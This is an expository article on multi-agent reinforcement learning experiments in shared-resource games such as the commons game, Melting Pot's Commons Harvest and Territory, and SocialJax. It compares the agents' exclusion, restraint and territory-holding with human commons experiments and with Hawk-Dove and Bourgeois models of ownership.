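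The other agents may not have learned to keep away. Hertz, Koster and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Matrix*, a review of learning agents as models of shared resource use, write that agents with a beam learned to deter others from coming too close. But the published measurements, apples collected and range roamed, would look much the same if unarmed agents kept walking in and the armed agent kept removing them. An experimenter could distinguish the two cases by counting hits at the edge of the territory during training. If the count fell while the apples inside remained plentiful, the neighbours would have learned to stay out, though they might be avoiding the beam rather than respecting a claim.

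### Why every agent would choose a beam

Perolat and colleagues also studied what happens when the other agents can arm themselves. They used Schelling diagrams, named after the economist Thomas Schelling, because the two-by-two tables from Gathering do not work for twelve players. A Schelling diagram reduces the game to one choice for each agent, in this case between a policy that uses the beam and one that does not. The horizontal axis gives the number of agents without a beam. Three curves show the average reward of armed agents, of unarmed agents, and of all agents together.

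After 3,000 episodes of training, the armed agents received more reward than the unarmed ones at every point on the diagram. Using the beam was therefore a dominant choice, meaning it brought more reward whatever the others did. If each agent chooses for itself, all twelve end up armed. But the group's average reward was highest with seven unarmed agents and five armed ones.

The group thus did best with five armed agents, rather than with none or only one. This is probably because five armed agents can limit harvesting over more of the map than one can, while with more than five, the time lost to aiming and absence outweighs the gain. The seven unarmed agents would lose out, and each could do better by arming itself.

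Early in training, after 500 episodes, when one agent gave up its beam, the others earned less whether or not they were armed, probably because an agent that spends no time shooting picks more of the shared fruit. By episode 3,000, with more than five agents already unarmed, another agent giving up its beam helped the remaining armed agents and hurt the unarmed ones. The armed agents then faced one fewer rival that could shoot back, while the unarmed agents presumably had one more competitor on the unguarded ground.

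These diagrams cannot show whether an owner-wins convention would be stable, because the armed option covers every policy that uses the beam, including one that fires at anything in range and one that fires only at intruders. To test the convention, an experimenter would need a third group of agents that defend the patches they reach first and retreat from patches that others already hold. The 2017 agents had no memory, so they could not have followed this rule reliably.

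### People in a similar game

The commons game closely follows one that researchers had already run with people. In *Lab Experiments for the Study of Social-Ecological Systems* (Janssen, Holahan and colleagues, 2010), groups of five participants collected tokens from a shared 29-by-29 grid on their computer screens. Each token was worth two cents, and tokens grew back faster where more neighbouring tokens remained. A greedy group would get only a few more than the 210 tokens present at the start, while a careful one could collect about 665 in a four-minute period.

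Groups that could neither talk nor punish one another emptied the grid in about 90 seconds, and did so even faster in their second and third periods than in their first. Something similar happened with the twelve learning agents between the naivety and tragedy phases. As the agents got better at picking, they left the whole group worse off.

Punishment had different effects in the two games. In some periods, participants could pay one token to take two from another participant, but this did not significantly increase the number of tokens collected. Participants fined without any chance to talk did not change their behaviour. The researchers suggest that someone who receives an unexplained fine cannot tell whether it was for harvesting too fast or in the wrong place. A beam stops its target from harvesting for 25 steps, so it works even if the target learns nothing from it, whereas a fined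 participant can carry on collecting tokens.

People did better when they could talk. In the 2010 experiment, written chat before a period raised a group's harvest by an estimated 92 tokens, and groups continued to do better after the researchers switched the chat off. In *TURFS in the lab* (Janssen and Ostrom, 2008), participants met face to face and informally agreed to divide up the space and harvest more slowly. The resource stayed open to everyone in all three rounds, so these borders depended on agreement. Participants who had been in an earlier experiment with private plots made effective rules sooner but tended to copy those plots. Newcomers needed an extra round to use the resource equally well and came up with a wider variety of rules.

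In a review, Hertz and colleagues, who include researchers from both the human and the agent experiments, compare these results. Agents held territory with a beam and became less equal, whereas people who could talk but not punish divided the space into regions of equal size. The researchers write that no reinforcement-learning model had yet explained why talking has this effect. They also warn that an agent starts from a random network and learns slowly, while a person starts with a lifetime of experience. The direct comparison they describe between people and agents comes from another game, Clean Up, in which players must sometimes leave the apples to clean a polluted river. Both people and agents took turns more when they could see how much each player had cleaned.

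*Effect of rule choice in dynamic interactive spatial commons* (Janssen, Goldstone and colleagues, 2008) reports the human experiment that comes closest to testing respect for property. In the first round, access was open, and groups of five emptied the grid in 82 seconds on average. In the second round, some groups had a rule that gave each participant a fifth of the grid. Participants could still cross the lines, but the computer had a 10% chance of catching each theft, with a fine of 5 tokens the first time, 10 the second and 15 after that. Among groups that could vote on the rule, those that adopted it collected 278 tokens per person, compared with 178 in those that did not.

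Until the computer first caught them, participants could expect to gain half a token from each theft, since they won one token and had a 10% chance of losing five. Even so, 30% never stole anything. They seem to have left another's holding alone even though taking from it was profitable, but convenience could explain some of this. Most thefts took place within a few squares of the border, and people stole more when their neighbour's plot was fuller than their own. Participants with plenty of tokens on their own plots may have had no reason to cross the border. A computer also allocated the claims, so the experiment did not test whether people would have yielded to a first arrival.

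In the third round, the plots and fines disappeared. Many groups stripped the grid as quickly as in the first round, but those that had voted for plots took 138 seconds on average, up from 81.

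## Orchards with walls: how entrances affect exclusion and inequality

The armed agent in the commons game could hold a territory because its eleven rivals had no beam. In another experiment, Perolat and colleagues gave all twelve agents the same beam and put walls around parts of the orchard. Rewards were less equal on the maps where one agent could easily guard an entrance. DeepMind's Melting Pot suite later included three games based on the same idea. Its best selfish agents picked an average of 16 apples each on open ground and 99 in rooms with a single doorway.

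### Four maps for twelve armed agents

The basic map has four walled regions, each with one entrance. Each of the other three maps changes this layout in one way. Perolat and colleagues measured equality on all four and checked whether the agent that did best in the first 1,000 episodes of training stayed ahead.

| Map | Equality | The early leader |
|---|---|---|
| One entrance per region | Lower | Lost its advantage later in training |
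| One entrance per region, with a richer corner | Lower | Stayed ahead |
| Three entrances per region | Higher | Had no advantage |
| No inner walls | Higher | Had no advantage |

The basic map, the map with extra entrances and the map without inner walls have the same number of apples in the same places, so the supply of apples cannot explain the differences between them. On the map with a richer corner, the apples in the top left are closer together, so they regrow faster.

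A group can have high equality and still do badly. In the version of the commons game used in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026), every learning method produced high equality, including two whose agents had eaten nearly all the apples by the end of an episode.

Low equality doesn't show whether the same agents win every time. If four agents each took one region and shared the harvest equally while the other eight got nothing, the equality measure would be 4/12, or 0.33, in every episode, even if a different four won each time. The researchers therefore also tracked the agent with the best record after 1,000 episodes. Some agent must lead at that point, if only by luck, so its later rewards are the informative part.

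Perolat and colleagues describe the leader on the single-entrance maps as the lucky agent that was first to learn how to exclude others. That agent need not have been the first to arrive in its region. All twelve agents start every episode without territory, so an agent that has already learned to guard an entrance could reach a region second, shoot the agent inside, take over and finish with the most apples. Under the Bourgeois rule, the region would have belonged to the agent that arrived first. The reward curves do not show who reached a region first, so they are no evidence that any agent yielded to an earlier arrival.

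On the basic map, the leader probably lost its advantage because the regions were equally good, so other agents could do as well elsewhere once they had learned to guard an entrance. When one corner is richer, only one agent at a time can have it to itself, and even a skilled guard elsewhere earns less.

It is still unclear why the same agent kept winning, since it had to retake its territory in every episode. It may have had more practice at fighting for the rich corner, or the others may have learned to go elsewhere. Changing which agent arrives first would help distinguish these explanations. If the usual winner attacked an equally armed agent that had reached the corner first, that would suggest it had been winning through fighting skill. If it withdrew, it might be respecting the new occupant's claim or simply avoiding a rival with a clear shot at the entrance.

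### Open ground, one doorway and two doorways

Melting Pot's three orchard games are called Commons Harvest: Open, Closed and Partnership. In Open, the apples are in patches on open ground. In Closed, they are in rooms that one player can defend. In Partnership, each room has two entrances, so defending it takes two players. The original 2021 versions each had sixteen players.

Each player sees a window of 11 by 11 squares and has a network with a memory of past observations, so unlike the agents of 2017, it could in principle remember who was at a patch earlier. Apples also grow back more slowly. At each step, an empty site has a 2.5% chance of refilling if at least three apples remain nearby, 0.5% if two remain and 0.1% if one does. With only one apple nearby, a site takes 1,000 steps on average to refill, as long as the whole episode.

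Leibo and colleagues trained groups with three learning algorithms: A3C, a well-established method; V-MPO, a newer one; and OPRE, designed for games with several agents. They also trained "prosocial" versions, in which each player received the group's average reward instead of its own. The table gives the average number of apples per player when agents played with the co-players they had trained with.

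| Players | Open | Closed | Partnership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish V-MPO | 16.3 | 99.4 | 21.1 |
| Selfish OPRE | 16.2 | 52.9 | 19.0 |
| Selfish A3C | 16.1 | 50.6 | 19.5 |
| Prosocial V-MPO | 65.7 | 26.1 | 45.3 |
| Random actions | 30.0 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

On open ground, selfish players trained for a billion steps collected about half as many apples as players that acted at random. As in the "tragedy" phase of the commons game, the trained players destroyed patches that random players are too slow to strip. All three algorithms ended up within a few apples of 260 in total, or about 16 for each of the sixteen players, probably because the players ate the apples present at the start and very little grew afterwards.

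Slow regrowth makes restraint harder to sustain. In the plus-shaped cluster of five sites from the previous section, leaving three apples standing now yields 0.05 apples per step, instead of 0.1 with the faster regrowth of 2017. For an agent with the same discount factor of 0.99, which the Melting Pot players also used, restraint is therefore worth 7 apples in total instead of 11.9, while stripping the cluster at once is worth 5. Restraint is still better if the agent has the cluster to itself, but stripping is better if a rival that takes everything comes by more often than about once every 155 steps. With the 2017 regrowth, the limit was once every 45 steps. Fifteen rivals together reach the new limit even if each comes by only once every 2,300 steps, which is more than two episodes.

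A doorway lets a player keep rivals below this limit. Every intruder has to come down the same corridor, so a player inside can guard that one spot, shooting anyone who enters, and still pick apples nearby. Once the player can reliably keep others out, it benefits from leaving apples to regrow. Leibo and colleagues describe this as turning one hard multi-agent problem into several easier single-agent problems.

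Besides their doorways, the maps differ in how hard the apples are to reach. A random player collected 30.0 apples in Open but only 0.3 in Closed, where it has to wander through a doorway before it can pick anything. A trained player needs navigation skills in Closed that it doesn't need in Open, and the walls make the apples slower to destroy even if nobody guards them. Some of the gap between 16.3 and 99.4 may come from these layout differences. The 2017 maps allow a better comparison because three of them have identical apples, although their inner walls also make some walks longer.

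Prosocial players did much worse than selfish ones in Closed, even though a guarded room can raise the group's total harvest. All sixteen players share every reward, so a player that guards a room receives only a sixteenth of the reward from the apples it saves, mixed in with rewards from everyone else's actions. Leibo and colleagues describe this difficulty of tracing a reward to its cause as a general problem for prosocial training. A selfish guard gets a much clearer signal because it later eats the apples it protects.

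The average of 99.4 doesn't show how many players went without apples. In *Melting Pot 2.0*, a revised version of the suite, Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2022) acknowledge that exclusion produces a lot of inequality in Closed. They point out that players could in principle harvest just as much by taking turns in the rooms, but they had never seen agents learn this without help. The suite's main score wouldn't reward taking turns over exclusion, because it is an average and doesn't depend on how the players divide the apples.

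### When strangers come to the orchard

Melting Pot also tests trained players among strangers from a separately trained population, and counts only the rewards of the players being tested. In Closed, the strangers shot readily but usually harvested with restraint once they controlled a room. In Open, they shot others and stripped the patches.

| V-MPO players | No strangers | 2 strangers among 16 | 6 strangers among 16 |
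|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish, in Closed | 99.4 | 96.8 | 91.4 |
| Prosocial, in Open | 65.7 | 24.5 | 13.4 |

The selfish players in Closed lost very little. Four of them still averaged 81.2 when the other twelve players were all strangers. It matters little who the intruder is, because a guard that shoots anyone coming down the corridor can keep intruders out whether or not they know any convention.

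In Open, the prosocial players' restraint worked only as long as everyone showed it, because anyone else could take the apples they left standing. Two strangers cut their harvest by more than half, and with six they did worse than selfish players, who had no restraint to exploit and collected 15.9. The two sets of strangers behaved differently, so comparing Open with walled orchards somewhat exaggerates the advantage of walls, but this doesn't affect the result in Open.

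One score from these tests may help explain why an early leader can stay ahead. Leibo and colleagues also trained "exploiters", which learn directly among the strangers of a particular test and give a rough idea of the highest possible score. In the Closed test with four players and twelve strangers, the exploiters should have had an advantage over the V-MPO players, who had never met these strangers, but the exploiters scored 0.0. They probably could not get past practised guards often enough to collect apples, and without any reward they had nothing to learn from. The V-MPO players, by contrast, had trained among opponents who were learning at the same pace. A slow learner on one of the 2017 single-entrance maps could get stuck in the same way as the exploiters, although it could still find apples in regions that nobody was guarding.

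### Two doorways and a trained-in border

In Partnership, selfish players did only slightly better than on open ground. Each room has two entrances, so a player that guards one leaves the other open, and a player that runs between them has little time to pick apples. It needs a partner to guard the other entrance. Leaving apples for later makes sense only if that partner keeps intruders out and doesn't harvest greedily itself, because either could use up the apples.

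Leibo and colleagues wanted to test for this kind of trust, but earlier work had shown that the learning algorithms of the time had great difficulty producing it. They therefore created trustworthy partners for the test by drawing an invisible line down the middle of each room and giving these agents a negative reward whenever they crossed it during training. The agents came to treat the line as a wall. Each agent's half of the room, with its one entrance, was now much like a room in Closed, so the agent learned to guard that entrance and harvest its own half with restraint. The researchers called these agents "good partners". They removed the penalty for the tests, but the agents had already learned to stay on their own side.

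The designers chose where the border in the room would run and punished every crossing, whether or not anyone was using the other half. Two good partners therefore look like neighbours who respect each other's property, but each should stay on its side even if the other half has no agent in it and is full of ripe apples. It stays because of the line, not because of force, the length of the walk or another agent's prior claim.

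Good partners helped only some of the tested players. V-MPO players averaged 21.1 among themselves, 28.3 with eight good partners among the sixteen players, and 35.1 with twelve. Selfish A3C players got 17.7 and 17.3 in the same two mixes, slightly less than the 19.5 they had among themselves. Prosocial V-MPO players fell from 45.3 among themselves to 12.5 with eight good partners and 4.6 with twelve. A good partner helps players inside its room but also helps keep others out, and the prosocial players may have been too peaceful to fight their way in.

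Even a high score in Partnership isn't necessarily a sign of trust. The selfish V-MPO players did best of all, with 102.4 apples each, when four of them joined twelve strangers who shot often and harvested greedily. The designers had thought partnerships would usually be impossible in this test. The strangers probably shot one another out of the game so often that they left plenty of apples for the four visitors, much as shooting reduced the number of harvesters in the original commons game.

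### Starting inside the room

The revised games in Melting Pot 2.0 have seven players, two of whom start inside the apple-growing area. In Partnership, a player who is shot out of the game always reappears outside this area and has to return through one of the corridors. Agapiou and colleagues again found that prosocial agents did best in Open and Partnership.

This start gives two players a prior claim without a race to the apples, which is closer to the biologists' experiments than the earlier games were. It still doesn't separate the effect of being first from the effect of having a good position, because the players inside can easily shoot anyone who comes through the narrow corridor.

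Behavior after a successful invasion would be more revealing. In one of the tests in Closed, the strangers will shoot an occupant if they get the chance. Agapiou and colleagues expected the occupant to come back and find the invader defending the corridor against it. The room then goes to whoever holds the better position at the moment. An invader following the Bourgeois rule, which respects prior occupancy, would not have shot the occupant. To test for this rule, an experimenter could let the newcomer start with a clear shot at an occupant that is facing the apples. If newcomers that could easily win held back only when the occupant had been there first, that would be good evidence that they respect prior claims. The Melting Pot scores do not include such a comparison.

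### A doorway that selfish agents did not use

More recent results suggest that a doorway doesn't always lead selfish learners to exclude one another. *SocialJax* contains its own versions of the three games, with seven agents and the same regrowth probabilities as Melting Pot. It trained agents with IPPO, a widely used algorithm in which each agent learns from its own observations, and varied the weight each agent gave to the others' rewards. At a weight of 0.25, an apple picked by another agent counts a quarter as much as one the agent picks itself.

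| Weight on others' rewards | Open | Closed | Partnership |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (selfish) | 67 | 71 | 69 |
| 0.25 | 70 | 191 | 136 |
| 0.5 | 283 | 311 | 292 |
| 0.75 | 393 | 323 | 328 |
| 1 (fully shared) | 420 | 338 | 342 |

Selfish agents scored almost the same on all three maps and left only one or two apples, with or without doorways, so they seem to have stripped the rooms as they did the open field. In the 2021 results, by contrast, a single doorway increased the harvest sixfold for selfish V-MPO agents and threefold for A3C agents.

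The two sets of scores are not directly comparable because the suites use different algorithms, maps and kinds of observation. *SocialJax* also notes that DeepMind had not released the code behind its published results. The seven *SocialJax* agents shared a single network, so none of them could learn to guard a room before the others did. This does not seem to explain the difference in scores, because the training curves were essentially the same when each agent had its own network. A doorway makes guarding easier, but the agents still have to discover that guarding increases their reward, and whether they do seems to depend on details of the training that nobody has yet isolated.

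The doorways mattered once agents gave a little weight to one another's rewards. At a weight of 0.25, the score nearly tripled in Closed (one doorway) and doubled in Partnership (two doorways), but hardly changed in Open (no walls). Closed had the highest score and Open the lowest, which is consistent with rooms that are easier to guard being easier to preserve. With fully shared rewards, agents did best in Open, since agents that already want to preserve the apples don't need walls, which only get in their way.

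Guarding is not the only possible reason for the results at 0.25. *SocialJax* also mixed agents trained on shared rewards with agents trained on individual rewards. In Open, one selfish agent severely damaged everyone else's harvest by taking the last apples in patch after patch. In Closed, it took more than one selfish agent to do such damage. The paper attributes this to the delay in moving between rooms. A lone selfish agent that has emptied one of the two rooms must find the entrance to the other and walk through it before it can take the remaining apples.

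Walls can preserve an orchard by making it easier to defend or harder to reach. The 2017 maps don't separate these effects, since each extra entrance makes a region both harder to guard and quicker to enter. An experimenter could separate them by training agents on each walled map with the beam switched off, but Perolat and colleagues made that comparison only on the large open map. If apples lasted longer behind a single entrance even when agents couldn't shoot, distance would explain part of the benefit that might otherwise be attributed to defence.

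## The Territory games in Melting Pot: rules, rewards and incentives to invade

Players in Melting Pot's Territory games claim walls by painting them in their own colour, whereas an agent that controlled a room in the orchard games left no mark on it. A painted wall keeps giving its claimant small rewards for as long as the colour stays. Everyone can see who claims each wall, but the rules don't protect claims. Any player can paint over another's wall, destroy it, or shoot the claimant out of the game for good. At the discount factor DeepMind used, a neighbour's wall is worth as much to a player as an unclaimed one, provided that the neighbour doesn't respond. Shooting a neighbour that holds many walls is worth far more, but a player that loses the fight loses all its own walls.

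### How Melting Pot tests agents

In Melting Pot, a game's map, objects and rules make up its substrate. A scenario tests agents, called the focal population, by placing them in a substrate with a background population of agents that the designers trained. The suite had 21 substrates and about 85 scenarios in 2021. The project's code repository, Google DeepMind's *Melting Pot*, now offers over 50 substrates and 256 scenarios.

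Focal agents can train on the substrate without limit, but they never train with the background players and don't learn during the test. Any adjustment they make to an unfamiliar player has to come from behaviour they learned in training and their memory of the current episode.

For the 2021 version, Leibo and colleagues defined three kinds of test. In resident mode, focal players outnumber the strangers, and the test usually measures whether their way of getting along survives a few outsiders. In visitor mode, strangers are the majority, and the test often shows whether a newcomer can pick up the local conventions. The universalization test fills every place with copies of one trained agent to show what happens if everyone behaves like that agent. The protocol that Agapiou and colleagues describe for the 2022 version has only the resident and visitor modes.

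Universalization, which fills every place with copies of one agent, helps check whether peace depends on a mix of different agents. Suppose nine agents live in peace because four are bold and five are timid. Nine copies of a bold agent would fight, but nine copies of an agent that follows the Bourgeois rule could still live in peace, because each would fight for its own walls and yield at everyone else's. Nine timid copies would be peaceful too, so passing the test doesn't prove that agents respect ownership. The ordinary tests partly check for the same problem, since Melting Pot draws each focal player independently and one agent can fill several places at once.

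The main score is the average total reward of the focal players. To compare results across scenarios, the designers rescale it so that the worst agent, usually one that acts at random, gets 0 and the best, usually an exploiter, gets 1. If the random agent earns 20 and the exploiter 120, an agent that earns 70 scores 0.5. Sometimes the exploiter does poorly, which makes other agents' scores look better than they should. In one Territory test among aggressive strangers, Agapiou and colleagues found that the exploiter did no better than the random agent.

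Scores in visitor mode don't count the rewards of the background players, who are the residents, so a visitor that leaves the residents' walls alone will score lower than one that takes them and goes unpunished. A high score is therefore no evidence that an agent respects claims. Both Melting Pot papers suggest also tracking the background players' average reward and how evenly it is spread among them, which could reveal a visitor that gained at the residents' expense.

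Leibo and colleagues list "Property/Ownership" among the concepts involved in Territory, along with reciprocity, fair sharing, convention following and stubbornness. They present these as features of possible solutions and call the list a rough guide. The two walled orchard games also have the property label, and in those games the successful players held their rooms by shooting intruders.

### From a grey wall to an income

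The 2022 rules work as follows.

1. Every resource wall starts out grey and unclaimed. Players cannot walk through it.
2. A player claims a wall by touching it with a paintbrush or by flinging paint up to two squares ahead. Flung paint also colours a second wall directly behind the first.
3. The paint stays wet for 25 steps. A wet wall has a dull colour and pays nothing. If anyone applies more paint during this time, the wait starts again.
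4. When the paint dries, the colour brightens. At every step from then on, the wall has a 1% chance of paying its claimant one point.
5. Any player can paint over a claimed wall at any time. The wall then belongs to the new painter, who must wait for the new coat to dry.
6. Two hits from a zapping beam destroy a wall, whoever claimed it. It becomes open floor for the rest of the episode, and nobody can claim it again.
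7. Two hits on a player remove it for the rest of the episode. All its walls turn grey at once.

Players can contest even a simple border because their paint reaches beyond the nearest square of wall. If two players stand on opposite sides of a wall two squares thick, the obvious border runs down the middle, since each can touch the layer facing it. But either player can paint through both layers and claim the one next to its neighbour. The designers remark that the neighbour might reasonably see this as somewhat aggressive, though less so than zapping.

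Players also have trouble watching the walls they own because they see nine squares ahead, five to either side and only one behind. A rival can repaint a wall behind a player without the player seeing it.

### What changed between the two versions

| | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Time for paint to dry | 100 steps | 25 steps |
| Hits that remove a player | One, as the text reads | Two |
| Sign that a wall is paying | A plus sign on the wall | A brighter colour |
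| Maps | Open, Rooms | Open, Rooms, Inside Out |

The 2021 text says that a zapped player leaves the game for good and doesn't mention a second hit. The 2022 text requires two hits but doesn't explain what the first one does. According to meltingpot-pz's *Territory*, which documents a version of the released games for another programming interface, the first hit freezes the player and the second removes it. A paper in *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) describes the same sequence in the Inside Out game.

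Neither source gives the length of the freeze. In Allelopathic Harvest, a Melting Pot game about planting berries, a first hit freezes its target for 25 steps and a player can fire again after 4. If the numbers in Territory are similar, a player who lands the first hit has plenty of time to land the second before the target can dodge or shoot back. Requiring a second hit would then give little protection against a determined attacker, unless a third player stepped in. But it does let defenders freeze a trespasser once and let it go, which is a milder response than the 2021 rules allowed.

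### What a wall is worth

Agents in both versions had a discount factor of γ = 0.99. A dry wall pays 0.01 points per step on average, so a player that expects to keep it values it at

0.01 + 0.01γ + 0.01γ² + … = 0.01 / (1 − 0.99) = 1.

A newly painted wall yields the same rewards, but they start later. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a 25-step delay reduces the wall's value to 0.99<sup>25</sup>, or 0.78, of what it would be without the delay. The 100-step delay used in 2021 reduces it to 0.37.

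These figures assume the episode has many steps left. With 100 steps left, a dry wall is worth 0.63 and a freshly painted one 0.41 under the 2022 rule. Under the 2021 rule, a freshly painted wall would be worth nothing, because the paint would dry just as the episode ended.

The next table compares a player's options, assuming nobody interferes. In the last row, the player shoots a neighbour that holds ten dry walls, then repaints all ten, one every three steps.

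| Action | Gain to the player, 2022 | Gain to the player, 2021 | Loss to the neighbour | Change for the group, 2022 | Change for the group, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paint a grey wall | 0.78 | 0.37 | 0 | +0.78 | +0.37 |
| Repaint a neighbour's dry wall | 0.78 | 0.37 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.63 |
| Destroy a neighbour's dry wall | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Remove a neighbour and repaint its ten walls | 6.8 | 3.2 | 10 | −3.2 | −6.8 |

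Repainting a neighbour's wall transfers its future reward to the new owner, and the reward it would have produced while the new paint dried is lost. That loss doesn't deter a selfish learner, which gains the same 0.78 whether the wall was grey or a neighbour's. An agent that paints grey walls and leaves its neighbour's alone may just be choosing the nearest ones. Walking ten extra steps reduces a wall's value by about 10%, so an agent gives up a little reward if it passes its neighbour's unguarded wall to reach a grey one ten steps further on. This would be better evidence of restraint, although avoiding being shot could also explain it.

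Players have reason to destroy a wall mainly to get past it. A player that destroys its own dry wall gives up 1, so to come out ahead it must gain at least two new walls on the other side under the 2022 rules, or three under the 2021 rules. The rest of the group permanently loses any income the destroyed wall would have produced.

Agents can also lose reward by avoiding conflict. The notes in meltingpot-pz describe truces in which every agent paints a small safe corner and leaves the valuable walls in between unclaimed. Each unclaimed wall that two neighbours both avoid reduces the group's reward by 0.78, more than three times the loss from one repainting.

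### The drying delay protects the holder

If the neighbour notices the theft and repaints the wall while the thief's paint is still wet, the thief earns nothing. For example, if the neighbour repaints after 10 steps, it must wait another 25 for its own paint to dry, so it loses 0.30 of the wall's original value of 1.

The longer the paint takes to dry, the more time the wall's holder has to respond. The table gives the value of repainting a neighbour's wall, assuming that the neighbour has a fixed chance at each step of coming by and painting it back, and that the invader gives up once this happens.

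| The holder paints the wall back | Value to the thief, 2022 | Value to the thief, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.78 | 0.37 |
| After 100 steps on average | 0.30 | 0.07 |
| After 20 steps on average | 0.04 | Less than 0.001 |

Shortening the delay to 25 steps therefore sped the game up and also made it more rewarding to take another agent's wall. The agent that takes the wall now gains about twice as much if the previous holder never returns, and over four times as much if the holder returns after about 100 steps. If agents left one another's walls alone more often in the 2021 version, the longer delay would be the first cause to suspect.

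Neither version of Territory fines thieves, whereas the human experiment with private plots did. A player can defend its claims only with its own brush and beam and any help its neighbours choose to give.

### Shooting the holder

A player that wants many of its neighbour's walls does better by shooting the neighbour first. Repainting ten walls one by one yields a reward of about 3 if the neighbour returns to each after 100 steps on average, and it gives the neighbour a reason to fight. Removing the neighbour yields 6.8, and the neighbour can never take its walls back.

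The obvious deterrent is that the attacker might lose. If it also holds ten dry walls, it stakes 10 to win 6.8. Let p be its chance of winning. The attack pays on average only if

6.8p > 10(1 − p),

which means that p has to be above 59%. Under the 2021 drying rule the prize is 3.2, and p has to be above 76%. An even fight costs the attacker 1.6 on average in the newer version and 3.4 in the older one.

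On these numbers, Territory belongs in a different part of the Hawk-Dove model from Gathering and the commons game. In those games a hit did little harm compared with the value of a good patch, whereas in Territory the loser forfeits everything it owns. Between two players with ten walls each, the harm from losing, C, is 10, while the prize, V, is at most 6.8, and only 0.78 if they are fighting over one wall. Because C is larger than V, an owner-wins convention could in principle be stable between them, provided that they can tell who the owner is and that each has about an even chance of winning a fight.

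The risk of retaliation can also deter repainting. A player with ten walls that repaints one of its neighbour's gains 0.78 if the neighbour doesn't respond and loses 1.6 on average if an even fight breaks out. It should therefore leave the wall alone if the chance of a fight is above about a third, or above one in ten with slower paint. But the neighbour would also lose 1.6 on average from the fight, and much less by painting the wall back. Shooting to defend a single wall makes sense for the neighbour only if trespassers usually retreat or if it can fire first.

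Unequal holdings weaken the deterrent. A player with two walls risks only 2 for the same prize of 6.8, so it gains from attacking a ten-wall neighbour whenever its chance of winning is above 23%. It also risks any walls it might have claimed later, which raises the threshold somewhat. Maynard Smith and Parker expected this kind of escalation from animals that were unlikely to find a territory elsewhere. An ownership convention would be hard to sustain on a Territory map with a few large holders and several players squeezed into corners.

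A fight between two players with equal holdings and equal beams can still be uneven. An agent that approaches from behind can stay out of sight until it is one square away, and in the newer version its first hit freezes the target. If such an ambush nearly always succeeds, the victim poses almost no risk to the attacker, and comparing C with V no longer gives the attacker a reason to hold back. Agents that respected one another's walls would also have to pass up easy shots.

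Bystanders can reduce the attacker's gain. When a player dies, its walls turn grey and any player can claim them. If a third player is as quick as the attacker and takes half of the ten walls, the prize falls from 6.8 to 3.7, and an attacker with ten walls of its own needs a 73% chance of winning for the attack to be worthwhile. The unclaimed walls can also draw in neighbours that had no part in the killing, which is how the designers expected local conflicts to spread.

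### The last painter and the first

The paint gives agents much better information about claims than they had in the commons game, but agents can't build lasting reputations under their colours. They changed places between training episodes, so the blue player in one episode could be a different agent in the next.

A wall's colour identifies its latest claimant. A newcomer that has never touched the wall can use this to follow an owner-wins rule, because another player has already claimed it. But suppose Red holds a wall for 500 steps and Blue then breaks the rule by painting over it. Once the paint dries, the wall looks exactly as it would if Blue had claimed it first. Red may remember its own claim, but a player arriving later sees only a blue wall. If Red and Blue both defend the wall as its rightful owner, this is the situation in which Maynard Smith and Parker expected fighting to return.

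The shade of a wall's paint shows players whether a claim is recent. When Blue paints over Red's wall, the wall is dull blue for 25 steps and then turns bright blue. After that, a wall Blue has held for 26 steps looks the same as one it has held for 900. In the 2021 version, the dull shade lasted 100 steps.

To respect the first claimant beyond that point, agents would have to rely on memory. Their networks have memory, but it may not reach back far. Agapiou and colleagues trained them on pieces of experience 100 steps long, which makes it harder to learn that something seen 300 steps earlier should affect what to do now. A rule based on a wall's current colour is much easier to learn. It can prevent conflict as long as agents don't paint over one another's walls, but once an agent does, the wall belongs to that agent under the same rule.

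An experimenter could test which of the two rules agents follow by varying who claimed a wall first. In half the trials, Red paints the wall and Blue later takes it. In the other half, Blue paints the same wall while it is still grey. Red then approaches, with both players in the same positions and the wall the same bright blue. If Blue gives way more often when it took the wall from Red, it is responding to the earlier claim, since the two cases look identical. If Blue defends the wall equally hard in both, the wall's colour alone, or self-interest, is enough to explain Blue's behaviour.

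## Territory: Rooms: a ready-made partition and its response to strangers

In Territory: Rooms, each of nine players starts in a separate room and earns reward by painting walls. A player can earn plenty of reward without ever meeting anyone. To enter a neighbour's room, it has to shoot a hole in the wall, which destroys a source of reward. When Leibo and colleagues tested this map in 2021, two of their three selfish learning algorithms earned over twenty times as much as players acting at random. Agents from the same populations earned very little when one of them was placed with eight aggressive strangers. Later work on the map suggests that some agents stay in their rooms because they never discover that leaving earns more reward, so the high scores may not mean that agents respect their neighbours' rooms.

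### How one invasion could spread

Leibo and colleagues call each room a player's "natural territory". The players can divide the rooms peacefully from the first step, using a policy that is easy to carry out. The researchers worry about what happens after one agent breaks this division.

Suppose Red shoots its way into Blue's room, wins the fight and starts painting Blue's walls. This leaves Red's room unguarded, so Green, on Red's other side, can break in without fighting at the entrance. Green then leaves its own room empty for the next neighbour. Each invasion makes another more attractive and leaves fewer walls to share.

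The 2021 scores give a rough idea of how much territory is worth. A wall that starts giving reward at step 100 and keeps the same owner until step 1,000 earns 9 points on average. The best population averaged 236.3 points per player, or about 27 walls each if a player paints one every three steps. With the slow-drying paint of 2021 and the same discounting as in the previous section, a player's own 27 dry walls are worth 27, while removing a neighbour and repainting its 27 walls is worth only 6.9. Attacking an equal neighbour is therefore worthwhile only if the attacker has at least an 80% chance of winning. Green could gain up to the same 6.9 without that fight, although Red may come back.

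For the conflict to spread, Green has to notice that Red has left and has to have learned that an empty room is worth entering. Agents that know nothing about invasion would stop the conflict at the first step, and their ignorance would look like restraint.

### Scores in peace

The table gives the average reward of the players being tested. As in the orchard games, prosocial agents trained on the group's average reward, and exploiters trained directly on the test in question.

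| Players | With training partners | Nine copies of one agent | Eight residents, one aggressor | One visitor, eight aggressors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A3C | 236.3 | 230.2 | 186.4 | 27.3 |
| OPRE | 220.3 | 192.6 | 158.0 | 6.2 |
| V-MPO | 54.4 | 56.0 | 128.0 | 5.7 |
| Prosocial A3C | 199.4 | 189.8 | 160.4 | 12.9 |
| Prosocial OPRE | 112.2 | 134.6 | 70.6 | 15.3 |
| Prosocial V-MPO | 233.3 | 220.6 | 161.5 | 4.3 |
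| Exploiter | – | – | 203.8 | 273.4 |
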